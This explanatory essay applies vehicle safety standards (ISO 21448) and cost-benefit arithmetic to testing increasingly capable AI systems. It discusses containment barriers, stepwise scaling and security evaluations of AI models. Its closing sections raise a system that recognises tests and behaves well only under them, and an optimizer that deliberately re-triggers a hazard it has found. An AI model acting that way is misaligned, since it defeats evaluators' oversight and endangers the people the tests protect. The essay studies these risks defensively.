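ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard for driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives carmakers a formal procedure for dangers they haven't identified. It covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. A particular situation on the road has triggered a weakness in the system, its limited ability to classify objects.

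ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft standard, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios are in Area 2, and unknown hazardous ones are in Area 3. When engineers discover a scenario in Area 3, it moves to Area 2, and they can test it directly. They can then improve the system, restrict where it operates, or have it hand control to the driver.

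*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes the basic aim as proving that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and showing that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown unsafe one. Engineers can't write a test for a scenario nobody has imagined, so they set a limit on the overall risk and gather evidence that the car stays below it. The limit might come from accident statistics, and the evidence might be a long drive without hazardous behavior.

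If hazardous events occur independently at an average rate of one per *X* kilometers, the chance of driving *d* kilometers without one is

e^(−*d*/*X*)

If a car averages one event per million kilometers, its chance of driving 3 million kilometers without an event is about 5 percent. A car that drives that far without an event therefore meets a limit of one event per million kilometers with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 500 kilometers a day would take 60 days to drive that distance. If one event occurs, the distance required rises to about 4.7 million kilometers. A major change to the car's software can make the earlier driving less relevant.

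The 2022 edition of the ISO standard added a clause under which manufacturers observe cars after customers start using a function, and evaluate and resolve problems. This can teach engineers about scenarios that their test drives never included, although the first customers to encounter one bear the risk.

The procedure suits ordinary traffic because weather and road signs aren't chosen to exploit a car's weaknesses. If a strange reflection causes an error once every 10 million kilometers, it will probably keep doing so at about that rate. An attacker who learned of the weakness could trigger the error every day, and so could an optimizer that gained from it. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to a separate standard. Testers of a strong optimizer need both kinds of analysis, because it can run into a hazard by accident and then trigger it again on purpose.

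### The cost of the most informative test

The most informative way to test a strong optimizer is to put it in the real environment with the same access it will have in use, but a failure in that test does real damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise says that the risk of developing and testing the company's models internally grows as they become more capable.

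A simple calculation shows when a test is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a harmful exploit, and *q* the chance that the test reveals the exploit if there is one. Write D_test for the damage if the exploit appears in the test, D_use for the damage if it appears in use, and *C* for the cost of running the test. If developers hold back any system that fails, then

benefit of the test = *p* × *q* × (D_use − D_test) − *C*

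The table uses made-up figures: a 1 percent chance of a harmful exploit, damage of $1 billion in use, and a cost of $1 million per test.

| Test | Chance of revealing the exploit | Damage in the test | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an isolated copy of the environment | 10% | None | Zero |
| In reality, with limited access and a way to stop | 80% | $10 million | $6.9 million |
| In reality, with full access | 95% | $950 million | −$0.5 million |

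The isolated test does no damage, but it reveals too little to be worth its cost. The test with full access reveals the most, but a failure there is almost as bad as a failure in use. The test with limited access does best because the barriers keep the damage to $10 million. That figure assumes that the barriers will contain the system being tested, which would be false if the testers had omitted a channel. If the damage were $950 million here too, the test would lose about $0.6 million on average.

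### Whether small steps are small enough

The usual answer is to strengthen systems gradually and test each one before building the next. If a new system is only slightly stronger than one people already understand, its failures should be similar in kind and not much more harmful. Developers can repair the barriers after each small failure, and they never have to test a very strong optimizer on barriers that were tested only with weak ones. OpenAI's trial of its long-running model fits this argument because staff saw the failures while few people had access.

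Critics object that the next system may differ in kind, so experience with earlier ones may not apply. One reason is that steady progress can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose an exploit needs five steps. A system that succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time completes the exploit in about 3 percent of attempts, while one that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes it in about 59 percent. Testers who record only complete exploits will see almost no successes and then a large jump.

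Testers can answer this version of the objection by measuring the separate steps, where progress is easier to see. Recent security tests of AI models fit that answer. Only GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, could break into Zero Energy, so the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a change in kind there. Both models solved some of Irregular's hard challenges, and on those the gap looks more like ordinary progress.

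Measuring steps works less well if the new system uses a method that its predecessors didn't have, because nobody will know which steps to measure. It also fails if a system can distinguish a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. A series of successful tests would then provide no evidence about the next stage, however small the increase in strength.

No amount of testing on earlier systems can settle whether a new kind of exploit is coming, but a small step is less likely to bring one than a large step, and it leaves less to repair if one appears. Taking small steps requires developers to be willing to delay the largest ones. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it rebuilt its safeguards. Such a delay is expensive, and a developer whose competitors don't wait has a strong incentive to cut it short.
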